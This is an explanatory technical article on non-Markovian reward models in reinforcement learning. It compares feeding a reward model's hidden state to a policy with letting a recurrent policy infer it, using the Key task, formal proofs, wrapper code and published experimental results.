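# Giving a policy the reward model's hidden state, or letting a recurrent policy infer it

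## Rewards that depend on history and the memory a policy needs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after every action, and in most applications a programmer writes the rule that computes it. Some goals are hard to write as a rule. For example, nobody has a formula for a good gymnastics routine, although judges can score one. For such goals, researchers train a second neural network, called the reward model, on human judgements of behaviour and use it to output a reward for each step.

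People often judge a stretch of behaviour as a whole, for instance from a video clip, and what they see early on can change how they judge the later part. A reward model that reproduces such judgements will sometimes give different rewards for the same action in the same situation, depending on what came before. An agent that chooses its actions from the present situation alone then lacks information that affects its reward, so it needs a memory. It can use the one already in the reward model, or have its own and learn what to store in it. There are also designs in between. The choice affects how long training takes and how heavily the agent depends on the reward model's internal workings.

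### Policies, states and observations

The usual model of a reinforcement-learning task is the Markov decision process. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving between states under each action, a reward function and a discount factor γ. A policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. At step $t$, the agent in state $s_t$ draws an action $a_t$ from the policy, receives a reward and moves to $s_{t+1}$. The sequence of states and actions is a trajectory, and its total reward is the return. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return. Usually γ is slightly below 1, and a reward $k$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^k$.

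"Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. Because of this, every finite Markov decision process has an optimal policy that is memoryless, meaning that it chooses actions from its current input alone, so the search for a good policy can leave memory out.

Partial observability takes that guarantee away. In a partially observable Markov decision process the agent receives only an observation $o_t$, which may omit part of the state (a robot's camera does not see through walls), and two situations that call for different actions can look identical. The common remedy is a recurrent network, a neural network that carries a list of numbers from one step to the next. Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, describe it as an update followed by a readout. With $m_t$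 for the list of numbers, the update is

$$m_t = f(m_{t-1}, o_t)$$

and the readout turns $m_t$ into action probabilities or action values. In a gated recurrent unit, a popular choice for $f$, the network computes for each entry of $m$ a gate between 0 and 1. That gate sets how much of the old value gives way to a new one. A gate near 0 leaves the entry as it was, which is how such a network can hold on to a fact for many steps. A policy with its own learned memory of past observations and actions is a recurrent policy.

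### When the reward looks back

The same difficulty arises when the agent observes its surroundings completely and only the reward is non-Markovian, meaning that it depends on earlier states and actions as well as the current ones. Gaon and Brafman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, give the example of a robot that earns a reward for bringing coffee only if somebody asked for it earlier and has not had it yet. If the robot's state records only the current requests and deliveries, a learning algorithm that assumes Markovian rewards may settle on never making coffee or always making it, depending on how often people ask and how much effort a cup takes.

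Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, brought such rewards into reward modelling with the following form:

$$G(\xi) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}), \qquad h_{t+1} = \delta(h_t, s_t, a_t)$$

Here ξ is a trajectory of $T$ steps and $G(\xi)$ is its return, the value a person puts on the whole trajectory. $R$ computes the reward for a single step from the current state, the action and the hidden state $h$, which holds whatever about the past still matters for the judgement. The hidden state starts every trajectory at a fixed value $h_0$, and the function δ updates it at each step from its old value and the current state and action. The reward at step $t$ uses $h_{t+1}$ because δ updates the hidden state before $R$ computes the reward. The environment then moves to $s_{t+1}$. If $R$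 does not depend on $h$, the formula reduces to the sum of independent step rewards that most earlier work on reward models assumed.

The hidden state $h$ may represent a fact about the world that the human judge notices and the agent's state omits, such as which part of a routine the gymnast has reached. It may also represent something in the judge's head, such as a mood or a habit of weighting the best and last moments of an experience above the rest. The mathematics is the same in both cases. The problem differs from partial observability in general because $h$ must never influence later states of the environment. An agent that knew $h_0$ and δ could therefore compute $h$ exactly from its own states and actions, whereas in a general partially observable task even an agent with perfect memory may be able to infer only probabilities.

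The agent is not given δ, so the reward model has to estimate $R$, δ and $h_0$ together from labelled trajectories. Early and colleagues use a long short-term memory network for this, an older relative of the gated recurrent unit. They train it to minimise the squared difference between the sum of its predicted step rewards and the labelled return. A recurrent reward model's hidden vector is the set of numbers it carries from step to step to summarise the trajectory so far. This vector is an estimate of $h$ and can be wrong.

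*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes freezing the trained reward model's parameters, querying it at every step, and training a policy $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ on the resulting rewards. This policy's only input is the current state, which is enough when the rewards are Markovian.

### The Key task

Early and colleagues built a small test problem, the Key task, that makes the trouble easy to see. The agent moves in a square whose sides run from 0 to 1, and its state is its position $(x, y)$. It has five actions: up, down, left, right and stay. A move shifts the position by 0.1, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 disturbs each coordinate, and an episode lasts 100 steps. Two rectangles matter:

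- The key zone covers $x$ from 0.4 to 0.6 and $y$ from 0.1 to 0.3.
- The treasure zone covers the same range of $x$, with $y$ from 0.7 to 0.9.

The hidden state is a single bit. It starts at 0, becomes 1 when the agent enters the key zone, and stays 1 until the episode ends. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each step in the treasure zone if the bit is 1, and nothing otherwise. The bit is not part of the agent's position. A program standing in for a human judge provides the rewards and labels in this task, so researchers can check any behaviour against the real rule.

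Suppose two agents are at (0.5, 0.5), halfway between the zones, at step 40, and only the first has already been to the key zone. If we ignore the noise, the first agent should go up. It reaches the treasure zone at step 42 and collects a reward on each of the 58 steps from then to the end. The second should go down, pick up the key at step 42 and reach the treasure zone at step 46, for 54 rewarded steps. If it goes up instead and stays in the treasure zone, it earns nothing.

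A memoryless policy gets the same input in both cases, so it must treat both agents alike. If it always goes up from (0.5, 0.5), the agent without the key ends up at a treasure that gives it no reward. If it always goes down, an agent climbing from the key zone turns back every time it reaches this point. Choosing at random lets some agents through in each direction, but with a lot of wandering.

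*Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) uses a two-state example to show how much return an agent can lose when states give the same observation. In one state, action A gives a reward of $R$ and moves the agent to the other state, where action B gives $R$ and moves it back. The wrong action gives $-R$ and leaves the agent where it is. With $R = 1$ and γ = 0.99, an agent that can tell the states apart gets a discounted return of 100. The best deterministic memoryless policy gets 1 and then −1 at every later step, for a return of −98. Choosing actions by coin toss gives an average return of 0. Alternating A and B, which requires remembering the last action, gives at least 98. Raising $R$ widens these gaps without limit, so a little missing information can do arbitrarily large harm.

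The Key task is milder than that, because a memoryless policy can sometimes choose routes so that the agent's position reveals whether it has the key. Suppose the agent starts near the side of the square, always walks down that side, enters the key zone from there and then climbs the middle. Any agent in the middle column above the key zone then has the key, and "up" is the right action there. This fails whenever the starting position or the noise puts an agent without the key into that column, and the training algorithm must also find the route. In Early and colleagues' experiments, agents that received no hidden state performed poorly even with the correct reward function. The claim about memoryless policies therefore applies to positions that the agent reaches both with and without the key, and how often this happens depends on the task.

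### A two-state reward machine

A finite automaton can represent the single bit of memory in the Key task. It has a fixed set of states and a rule that determines the next state from the current state and the latest event. Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced a version for reinforcement learning, the reward machine, whose states record the reward-relevant history and whose transitions produce rewards. In its simple form, it consists of a finite set of states $U$, an initial state $u_0$, a set of terminal states (possibly empty), a transition function and a reward function. A separate labelling function maps what happens in the environment to the events that the machine takes as input, such as "the agent is in the key zone".

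For the Key task two states suffice, $u_0$ for "no key yet" and $u_1$ for "has the key":

| Current state | Agent's position | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$ | outside the key zone | $u_0$ | 0 |
| $u_0$ | inside the key zone | $u_1$ | 0 |
| $u_1$ | outside the treasure zone | $u_1$ | 0 |
| $u_1$ | inside the treasure zone | $u_1$ | 1 |

The machine has no terminal state because the clock ends the episode, and no transition leads from $u_1$ back to $u_0$ because the agent cannot lose the key. The automaton state is the machine's current state, here $u_0$ or $u_1$. The term also applies to the current state of an automaton extracted from a trained reward model. "Reward-model state" means either the hidden vector or the automaton state, where the difference does not matter.

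A finite machine can track a count that has a ceiling, but not an unbounded one, such as how often the agent has visited some place. In Charger, Early and colleagues' variant of the Key task, a charge level rises by 0.02 for each step in a charging zone, up to 1, and sets the reward in the treasure zone. A machine with 51 states could track the 51 possible levels exactly, though a single number would be more elegant.

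Joining the machine's state to the agent's position gives a larger state, and on this larger state the reward is Markovian again. The idea of expanding the state for this purpose goes back to Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996), in *Rewarding Behaviors*. Simple hand-made encodings existed already, and they cite suggestions by Boutilier and Puterman from the year before. Their own contribution was a general method. A designer writes the reward condition as a formula about the past, and an algorithm works out which facts about the history the state must carry. One of their standard formulas pays for reaching a goal if a command came at some earlier time. Read "treasure zone" for the goal and "key zone" for the command, and it is the Key task. They also point out that attaching the whole history to the state would work in principle, but the number of states then grows exponentially with the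 length of the episode, while a condition like this one needs a single bit. (That the expanded process has the same optimal behaviour as the original is something they prove.)

### Four designs and three criteria

Bacchus and colleagues start from a formula that a person wrote down. With a learned reward model there is no formula, only a network and its hidden vector, and several ways to give the policy the memory it needs:

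- The policy receives the environment state joined to the reward model's hidden vector. It remains memoryless, because the reward model does the remembering. A policy with a reward-model state as part of its input is an augmented policy.
- The policy receives the environment state joined to an automaton state that someone has extracted from the reward model. This too is an augmented policy, with one label from a short list in place of a vector of real numbers.
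- The policy is recurrent. It receives observations, actions and perhaps rewards, and learns for itself what to keep.
- The reward-model state helps during training only. For example, the network that estimates future rewards in training may receive it, while the policy that will finally act does without and relies on a memory of its own.

Three criteria bear on the choice. The first is experience, the number of steps of interaction with the environment the agent needs before it performs well. The second is exploitation, in which the policy uses the reward model's errors to raise the learned return while the true return stagnates or falls. The learned return is a trajectory's total reward according to the reward model, and the true return is its total according to the objective the reward model is meant to capture. In the Key task, the true return is the number of steps spent in the treasure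 zone with the key. A policy that receives the reward model's hidden state has an additional input through which it might learn to exploit the model's errors. The third criterion is how much of the old policy still works after developers collect new judgements and retrain the reward model, because the new hidden state may encode the same history in different numbers.

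## What the reward model's state adds to what the policy already sees

Passing the reward model's hidden state to the policy could supply information the policy cannot get any other way, or it could put information the policy already has into a form that is easier to use. In the Key task, only the second is possible. A memoryless policy that receives the hidden state can be optimal there, and so can a recurrent policy that does not receive it. Both results depend on conditions that some common kinds of reward model do not meet.

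### A memoryless policy on the pair can be optimal

From here on, $R$, $\delta$ and $h_t$ stand for the trained reward model's reward function, update rule and hidden vector, whether or not they match the judge's. $D(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that the environment moves from $s$ to $s'$ under action $a$. The pair $(s_t, h_t)$ is a Markov state for the learned reward, which can be proved in three steps.

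1. The next environment state depends only on the current state and action, with probability $D(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. This is the assumption that everything except the reward is Markovian.
2. The next hidden vector is $h_{t+1} = \delta(h_t, s_t, a_t)$, which is certain given the pair and the action. Therefore
$$P(s_{t+1} = s',\, h_{t+1} = h' \mid \text{history}, a_t) = D(s' \mid s_t, a_t)\,\mathbf{1}[h' = \delta(h_t, s_t, a_t)],$$
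where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.
3. The reward is $R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1})$. Substituting for $h_{t+1}$ gives $R(s_t, a_t, \delta(h_t, s_t, a_t))$, a function of $s_t$, $h_t$ and $a_t$ alone.

The pair and the action thus fix the reward and the probabilities of the next pair, and earlier history adds nothing. That makes the pair the state of a Markov decision process. If the environment has finitely many states and actions and episodes have a fixed length, only finitely many hidden vectors are reachable from $h_0$, so some memoryless policy $\pi(a \mid s, h)$ is optimal. (Continuous states need extra technical assumptions.) The optimal action values satisfy

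$$Q^*(s, h, a) = R(s, a, h') + \gamma \sum_{s'} D(s' \mid s, a) \max_{a'} Q^*(s', h', a'), \qquad h' = \delta(h, s, a).$$

At (0.5, 0.5) in the Key task, "up" can now have one value with the key and another without it.

The proof does not depend on how the network computes the reward. For example, one of Early and colleagues' architectures predicts the return so far from the hidden vector and uses the difference between successive predictions as the step reward. That reward depends on both $h_t$ and $h_{t+1}$, but $h_{t+1}$ is a function of the pair and the action, so step 3 still holds.

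Bacchus and colleagues proved an early result of this kind about expanded states. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2011) considers a reward for the first time some fact becomes true. The original process has two states, "false" and "true", and the expanded process has four because it also records whether the fact has been true before. Every trajectory of the original corresponds to exactly one trajectory of expanded states, with the same probabilities and rewards, so a policy on the expanded states keeps its value when translated back into a history-dependent policy. *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (2017) contains the corresponding theorem for states joined to automaton states.

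*Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (Sinha and Mahajan, 2024) gives a more general test for any summary that the agent updates from the old summary, the last action and the newest observation. A policy that reads only the summary can perform as well as one that reads the full history if the summary, together with the action, predicts the expected reward and the next summary as accurately as the full history does.

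Even when the proof holds, a policy may also need to know the time step if episodes have a fixed length. *Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the state includes it in such cases. Suppose the charge in Charger is 0.5, and leaving the charging zone now would allow 40 steps in the treasure zone, for a return of 20. One more step of charging gives 39 steps at 0.52, or 20.28, so the agent should stay. If leaving now would allow only 20 steps in the treasure zone, leaving gives 10 and staying gives 9.88, so the agent should leave, even though its position and charge are the same.

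The proof also applies only to learned return. A reward model's key bit might switch on when the agent merely passes close to the key zone. A policy given the pair can then be optimal for this model while taking agents to the treasure without the key. In the middle of the square, its input does not distinguish these agents from those that have the key. A recurrent policy could distinguish them because it receives the actual positions, but doing so would not increase the learned reward it is trained on.

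### A recurrent policy can compute the same vector

Writing out the update rule from the start of an episode gives

$$h_1 = \delta(h_0, s_0, a_0), \qquad h_2 = \delta(\delta(h_0, s_0, a_0), s_1, a_1),$$

and so on. Each $h_t$ is therefore a fixed function $\sigma_t$ of the states and actions before step $t$. Sinha and Mahajan call it the history compression function.

Replacing $h_t$ with $\sigma_t(s_0, a_0, \dots, s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$ in any augmented policy $\pi(a \mid s_t, h_t)$ gives a policy that chooses the same actions with the same probabilities but reads only the history. A recurrent policy can implement it by holding a copy of $\delta$ in its weights and starting its memory at $h_0$, so the best recurrent policy is at least as good as the best augmented policy. It cannot be better, because the earlier proof shows that no use of the history beats the best memoryless policy on $(s_t,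 h_t)$. Both designs therefore have the same maximum learned return. The entropy of $h_t$ given the history is zero, so receiving $h_t$ gives no additional information to a policy with access to the full history.

This applies to an ideal recurrent policy, one with enough capacity and a training procedure that finds the right weights. In practice, the two designs pose different learning problems. In the Key task, an augmented policy has to learn what to do for each value of an input it already receives, whereas a recurrent policy has to discover, from rewards that arrive many steps later, that it should remember passing through one particular rectangle.

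The hidden vector can, however, contain information that is irrelevant to the reward. When Early and colleagues plotted two-dimensional hidden vectors from the Key task, those from their best architecture separated "key" from "no key", but also formed groups by the agent's starting position. The reward does not depend on that position, so a policy has to learn to ignore it. A recurrent policy may also need less information than $h$ contains. Ni and colleagues prove that a summary that predicts rewards and the next summary always determines the optimal action values, but a summary can determine those values without predicting both. For example, if an agent at the bottom of the square has two steps left, every action value is zero with or without the key.

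There is some evidence that the form of the state matters. In Early and colleagues' Timer task, the treasure zone gives a reward of −1 per step up to step 50 and +1 per step afterwards, so the hidden state is the step count. In their Lunar Lander task, a simulated craft must spend 50 steps on a landing pad and then take off and hover. On both tasks, agents trained with the best learned reward model outperformed agents that received the true hidden state and the true reward. The learned vector cannot contain more reward-relevant information than the true hidden state, so the advantage must come from easier learning. But the experiment changed both the state and the reward function, and the learned rewards may have been easier to learn from. None of the baselines was a recurrent policy, so the results don't measure the gap between giving a policy the hidden state and letting a recurrent policy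 infer it.

### When the pair is not a Markov state

Step 1 of the proof fails if the policy does not fully observe the environment. Suppose a wall with two doorways crosses the middle of the Key task's square. One doorway is blocked in each episode, and the agent can see which one only from a window near its starting point. Which doorway is open does not affect the score of any step, so training a reward model on returns does not teach it to store this information. When the agent later stands between the doorways, its observation and the hidden vector are the same whichever doorway is open. An augmented policy then needs its own memory as well as the reward model's. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2024) excludes this case by assuming that the observed states are Markovian and that only the internal states behind the reward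 are hidden.

Such a gap can greatly reduce return, as in Singh and colleagues' two-state example, but closing it does not always require memory of what happened. In an example by Sinha and Mahajan, an agent moves along a row of cells and observes only whether its cell is one colour or the other. In each cell, one action gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent right, while the other gives a reward of −1 and sends it back to the start. At γ = 0.9, the best deterministic policy based only on the current colour gets a discounted return of about 4.0 out of a possible 10. Adding a clock would close the gap, since the right sequence of actions is the same every time.

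The pair can also fail to be a Markov state if the hidden state influences the environment, which Early and colleagues' formulation rules out. For example, a judge watching live might stop the episode after the third identical manoeuvre but never deduct points for repeats. The number of repeats then affects what happens next. The pair would still be a Markov state if the hidden vector contained that number. But the reward model learns only to predict scores, and repeats don't change the step scores, so its training doesn't require it to record the number.

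The remaining failures in this group come from passing on the wrong vector. A summary can predict the present reward perfectly and still lack the information needed to predict later rewards. The current reward itself is an extreme example. In the Key task it is 0 everywhere outside the treasure zone, so at (0.5, 0.5) it is the same with and without the key. It meets the first of Sinha and Mahajan's requirements if the policy also receives the position and the reward belongs to the current step, but it cannot predict its own next value. Predicting its own next value is not enough either, because a constant summary does that perfectly, as Ni and colleagues point out. An embedding from a late layer of a reward model may hold only what the current score requires, so a developer who uses one needs to check whether it also holds the information needed for later rewards.

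**The LSTM's two vectors.** A long short-term memory network carries two vectors from one step to the next, a cell vector $c_t$ and an output vector

$$y_t = g_t \odot \tanh(c_t),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and the gate $g_t$ has entries between 0 and 1. The next update uses both, so the network's hidden vector, in the sense of everything it carries forward, is $c_t$ and $y_t$ together. Programming libraries often label only $y_t$ the "hidden state", and it is easy to pass that on alone. Consider a constructed case with a single memory unit whose cell is 0 before the agent has the key and 2 afterwards. Let the gate be 0.99 in the treasure zone and 0.01 elsewhere. In the treasure zone the output is 0.95 with the key and 0 without it, which is all that correct rewards require. At (0.5, 0.5) the two outputs are 0.01 and 0, and a policy that receives only the output can hardly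 tell them apart. Adding the cell vector solves the problem. A gated recurrent unit does not have it, because it carries a single vector.

**Transformers.** A Transformer, the architecture of most language models, computes its output at each step by combining information from all the earlier steps. Early and colleagues considered Transformers an unnatural fit for their formulation because they have no direct counterpart to a hidden state that moves forward in time. Ni and colleagues describe the missing property as the ability to compute the new summary from the old one, the last action and the new observation, which recurrent networks can do. A Transformer would have to carry forward intermediate results for every past step, and this set grows as the episode goes on. In the Key task, its output at (0.5, 0.5) might describe only the position, and the network could check the earlier steps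 for a visit to the key zone only once the agent reaches the treasure. The rewards would all be correct, but a memoryless policy with that output as its extra input would lack the key bit. A recurrent policy loses no information by not receiving the output, because the output is still a function of the history.

### When the history does not determine the state

The equivalence argument fails if the reward model has inputs that the policy lacks. Suppose a key is placed at random in one of two boxes, and only the reward model receives the overhead camera feed that shows which. If the hidden vector records the box, an augmented policy can go straight to it. A recurrent policy without the camera picks the wrong box half the time, however good its memory. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (2026) notes that the reward channel can carry information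 about a hidden state, so past rewards can supply some of the missing information if the recurrent policy receives them as inputs. But a reward for opening the right box comes too late to help choose it. The camera also weakens the case for the augmented policy, because step 2 of the sufficiency proof now requires the pair to predict the camera's next reading as accurately as the full history does.

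Randomness inside the reward model has a similar effect. Kausik and colleagues allow a person's internal state to be drawn at random, with probabilities that depend on what has happened so far. For example, a coin toss at the start of each episode might set a simulated judge's mood, which decides whether the left or the right treasure gives reward. A policy that receives the mood always gets the reward, while one that receives only states and actions gets it half the time on average. An ordinary recurrent reward model is deterministic once trained, so this matters only for models that sample part of their state. The extra information is then about a simulated mood, and a policy that uses it to raise the learned return may not please a real person in a different mood.

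Finally, the policy must have access to its own past actions if $\delta$ uses them. For example, pressing a button might switch the hidden bit on without changing anything the agent observes. A deterministic recurrent policy can infer its past actions from its observations. But most policies act partly at random during training, so observations alone do not reveal whether the agent pressed the button. Developers can fix this by adding the previous action to the policy's input. The Key task does not need this because the positions alone determine the bit.

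### Rewards that depend on later steps

Some preference models score an action by what followed it, so they have no state that a policy can use when it acts. *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Fang and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observation that people tend to judge a choice by its outcome. Its reward model has the form $r(s_t, a_t \mid \sigma_{t:t+k})$, where $\sigma_{t:t+k}$ is the trajectory segment from step $t$ to step $t+k$. An encoder compresses that segment into a vector $z_t$, using only the current and later steps.

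Gao and colleagues motivate the hindsight model with a gamble. One action has a 10% chance of leading to a good state and a 90% chance of leading to a bad one. The alternative always leads to a neutral state and is the better choice on average. The preference data contain only four comparisons, and in three of them a lucky gamble beats something else. A model with Markovian rewards can fit these preferences by giving credit to the gamble itself. Such models rated the gamble above the safe action in almost half of 500 training runs, even though all of them predicted every preference correctly. The hindsight model can credit the gamble only when the good state follows, and it consistently rated the safe action higher after Gao and colleagues averaged over outcomes.

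That averaging is how they get a reward the policy can train on:

$$r(s_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim f(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)}\big[r(s_t, a_t, z)\big]$$

Here $f$ is a learned distribution over the futures that tend to follow $s_t$ and $a_t$ in a large set of unlabelled trajectories. A policy can't take $z_t$ as an input, because $z_t$ depends on the action the policy has yet to choose and on later steps. The policy doesn't need $z_t$ either, because the reward is Markovian once it is averaged over these futures, so a memoryless policy on $s_t$ is enough.

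The method does well on some tasks with real human preferences. On a task where a simulated hand manipulates a pen, it scored 70.9 against 14.1 for Markovian rewards, though it was slightly behind on one of the walking tasks (64.1 against 69.5). It does not solve the problem of the Key task, because the averaged reward for a step in the treasure zone is the same whether or not the agent has been to the key zone.

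### Language models already read the history

When a language model is the policy, as in one of Kausik and colleagues' examples, an action is the next token (a word or part of one) and the state is the text so far, so the policy's current input is the whole history. If the reward model reads the same text, its internal state, however elaborate, is a function of what the policy already reads, and the choice between designs affects only ease of learning. The conditions above allow exceptions, for example when the reward model also receives a reference answer or the text is longer than the policy can read at once.

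### A checklist

These questions separate a choice about information from one about ease of learning.

1. Does the reward model receive anything that the policy never receives? Compare the two lists of inputs, including past actions. If something is missing, passing the state on may add real information, and so may giving the policy the missing input directly.
2. Does the reward model sample part of its state, or use later steps? A sampled state is extra information about the simulation. A state that needs later steps is not available when the policy acts.
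3. Would the policy need a memory even if the reward were Markovian? If so, it needs one of its own in either design.
4. Does the vector survive a restart? Save it in the middle of a trajectory, load it into a fresh copy of the reward model, run the remaining steps and compare the rewards with those of an uninterrupted run. A difference means that the vector is incomplete, as when someone has left out an LSTM's cell vector. A Transformer's step output offers nothing to load and fails at once.
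5. Can a large recurrent network predict the vector from the policy's own inputs, on trajectories it has not trained on? A very small error shows that the information is there. A large one is ambiguous, since the information may be missing or merely hard to extract.

The two designs can reach the same learned return if the policy and the reward model receive the same inputs, the reward model's hidden state is deterministic and doesn't depend on later steps, the environment is fully observed, and the hidden-state vector is preserved across restarts. They would then differ only in how easily training reaches that return.

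## Feeding the hidden vector to the policy

To build an augmented policy, a developer only has to append the reward model's hidden vector to the observation. The reward model already updates this vector at every step to compute the reward, and the reinforcement-learning algorithm can stay the same. Early and colleagues built and tested such agents. They say earlier researchers had used a learned model either to produce rewards or to extend the agent's state, but had not used one model for both.

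### The procedure

The developer first trains the reward model on labelled trajectories and freezes its parameters. The frozen model then goes into a wrapper, a piece of code that sits between the agent and the environment and offers the agent the same two functions as an ordinary environment:

```
reset():
    s = environment.reset()
    h = h0
    return join(s, h)

step(a):
    s_next, done = environment.step(a)
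    h = delta(h, s, a)
    r = R(s, a, h)
    s = s_next
    return join(s, h), r, done
```

The agent calls `reset` at the start of every episode and `step` after choosing an action, and `done` marks the end of the episode. `step` computes the new hidden vector and the reward before it replaces `s`, because both `delta` and `R` need the state in which the agent acted.

Around the wrapper, training runs as usual:

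1. The agent receives $(s_t, h_t)$ and chooses $a_t$.
2. It calls `step` and gets back $(s_{t+1}, h_{t+1})$, the reward $r_t$ and the end-of-episode mark.
3. It saves all of this, including the old pair $(s_t, h_t)$, in a replay buffer, which is a store of past transitions.
4. It draws a random batch from the buffer and updates its networks.

In the Key task, Early and colleagues used a deep Q-network for the last step. This network takes the position and the hidden vector and outputs an estimated value for each of the five actions. Each update moves the estimate for the stored action towards

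$$r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1}, h_{t+1}, a'),$$

or towards $r_t$ alone if the episode ended there. A stored transition contains both hidden vectors, so the algorithm can use it without replaying the steps that led up to it. The stored vectors stay correct for as long as the reward model stays frozen.

The developer also has to keep gradients from the policy's loss from flowing back through $h$ into the reward model, because training could then change the reward to suit the policy. Saving $h$ in the buffer as plain numbers blocks these gradients.

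### Which vector goes with which state

Early and colleagues describe the agent's observation at time $t$ as $s_t$ joined to $h_{t+1}$, the vector after the update. Taken literally, this is impossible in their general formulation, because $h_{t+1}$ depends on $a_t$, which the agent has not chosen yet. They probably mean the wrapper's output at the end of the step, which joins $h_{t+1}$ to the environment's new state $s_{t+1}$, as in the code above.

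However, the literal pairing does work in their navigation tasks, the four set in the small square. The reward models there take only the agent's position as input, so $\delta$ can process $s_t$ before the agent acts. Either pairing then gives a Markov state, but only under the literal pairing does the vector already reflect the current position. When an agent first enters the key zone, the vector records that it has the key under the literal pairing but not yet under the code's pairing, where the policy can infer this from the position. If the reward model takes actions as input, only the code's pairing is possible.

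It is a mistake to pair $s_{t+1}$ with $h_t$, which can easily happen if the wrapper assembles its output before updating the hidden state. An agent that has just climbed out of the key zone would then still receive "no key", so it would turn back once and lose two steps. A late vector does more damage if the agent can reverse the hidden state. Suppose pressing a button flips a hidden switch. With a late vector, the agent does not find out in time that its first press worked, so it may press again and undo it.

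It is also unclear whether the policy received the LSTM's cell vector. The paper mentions only "the LSTM hidden state", which has two entries and is the input to the rest of the reward model. If the policy received only those two numbers, its vector was incomplete in the sense of the previous section. The agents' good results would then mean that the two numbers were enough for these tasks, not that leaving out the cell vector is safe in general.

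### Five tasks with labels from a program

The experiment covered the Key, Charger, Timer, Moving and Lunar Lander tasks. In Moving, the treasure zone slides left and right by 0.02 per step, so the hidden state is its position and direction. Lunar Lander is a modified version of a standard benchmark. The agent receives eight numbers describing the craft's position, motion and leg contacts, and it sets the throttles of two engines for up to 500 steps. It earns 1 for each step on the landing pad until the hidden count of those steps reaches 50. After that, it earns 1 for each step with both legs off the ground and another 1 for each step inside a hover zone above the pad. A bonus of at most 0.2 per step rewards slow, upright flight near the right place.

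The oracle, a program that stands in for the judge, labelled whole trajectories with their true returns. For each navigation task, Early and colleagues collected 5,000 trajectories of 100 steps from an agent acting at random. They discarded a trajectory if the data already contained enough with the same outcome. In the Key task, for example, they allowed up to a quarter of the trajectories to be without the key, up to a quarter with the key but no treasure, and up to half with both.

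In Lunar Lander, random actions would almost never land the craft and lift it off again. Early and colleagues therefore took 12,000 trajectories left over from training agents on the true reward and hidden state, and kept 9,762.

These conditions are favorable for a reward model. In practice, a person would have to assign exact numbers to thousands of trajectories, and a developer who does not know that a key matters cannot balance the data by who holds it. The dataset is also large. The trajectories for one navigation task contain 500,000 steps, while a policy trained for only 40,000 (400 episodes of 100 steps).

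### Four reward models

In all four architectures, a feature extractor first turns each step into a list of numbers (32 of them in the navigation tasks), and a small head network at the end makes the prediction. They differ in what comes between:

- The *memoryless network* passes each step's features straight to the head and adds up the predicted rewards. It is the usual reward model, and the baseline here.
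- The *return LSTM* predicts the return so far from the hidden vector, and takes the difference between successive predictions as the step reward.
- The *step-reward LSTM* predicts each step's reward from the hidden vector and adds up the rewards.
- The *skip LSTM* does the same, but its head reads the current step's features as well as the hidden vector. The features skip past the LSTM, hence the name.

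Early and colleagues trained ten copies of each and measured the mean squared error on held-out trajectories. Each cell in the table shows the error in the return, followed by the error in the reward for a single step.

| Task | Memoryless network | Return LSTM | Step-reward LSTM | Skip LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timer | 130.8 / 0.217 | 3.151 / 101.8 | 7.313 / 0.263 | 0.605 / 0.073 |
| Moving | 22.24 / 0.068 | 13.04 / 3.033 | 11.13 / 0.069 | 5.307 / 0.026 |
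| Key | 7.764 / 0.011 | 0.360 / 0.010 | 0.488 / 0.002 | 0.391 / 0.001 |
| Charger | 7.783 / 0.025 | 0.689 / 0.037 | 0.628 / 0.005 | 0.125 / 0.001 |

As expected, the memoryless network predicts returns poorly in every task. In Timer, the return LSTM predicts returns fairly accurately, but its step rewards are very inaccurate. Training corrected only its prediction for the complete trajectory, so its predictions for partial trajectories could vary erratically, and the differences between them are the rewards an agent would train on. A developer who checks only the predicted returns can therefore approve a reward model that is useless for training a policy.

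In the Key task, the reward depends on both the agent's position and the key. The step-reward LSTM's head receives only the hidden vector, so the vector's two numbers must encode both. The skip connection helps because it lets the skip LSTM's head get the position from the features, leaving the hidden vector to represent only the key.

Although the skip LSTM is free to drop the position from its hidden vectors, in the Key task they still reflect the starting position and whether the agent is in the treasure zone. But they are tidier than those of the other models. In Timer they lie along a curve ordered by time, with wide gaps around step 50, when the treasure's reward changes sign. In Lunar Lander a similar gap separates craft that have completed their 50 steps on the pad from those that have not. In Charger, Early and colleagues could recover the charge level from the vector. These plots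 show the best of the ten copies for each architecture, so they illustrate what the design can produce, which a single training run may not match.

### How the agents did

Early and colleagues then trained one agent on each reward model. For the navigation tasks, they used deep Q-networks for 400 episodes. For Lunar Lander, where the throttle settings are continuous, they used Soft Actor-Critic for 800 episodes. Soft Actor-Critic trains a separate policy network and gives it a bonus for varied actions. The agents trained only on learned rewards, and the oracle scored their trajectories afterwards, so the reported results are true returns.

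Two comparison groups of agents trained on the true reward. One received the true hidden state as well as the environment state, while the other received only the environment state and did poorly. Among the agents with learned rewards, those using the skip LSTM came closest to the group given the hidden state, and they are the ones that beat it in Timer and Lunar Lander.

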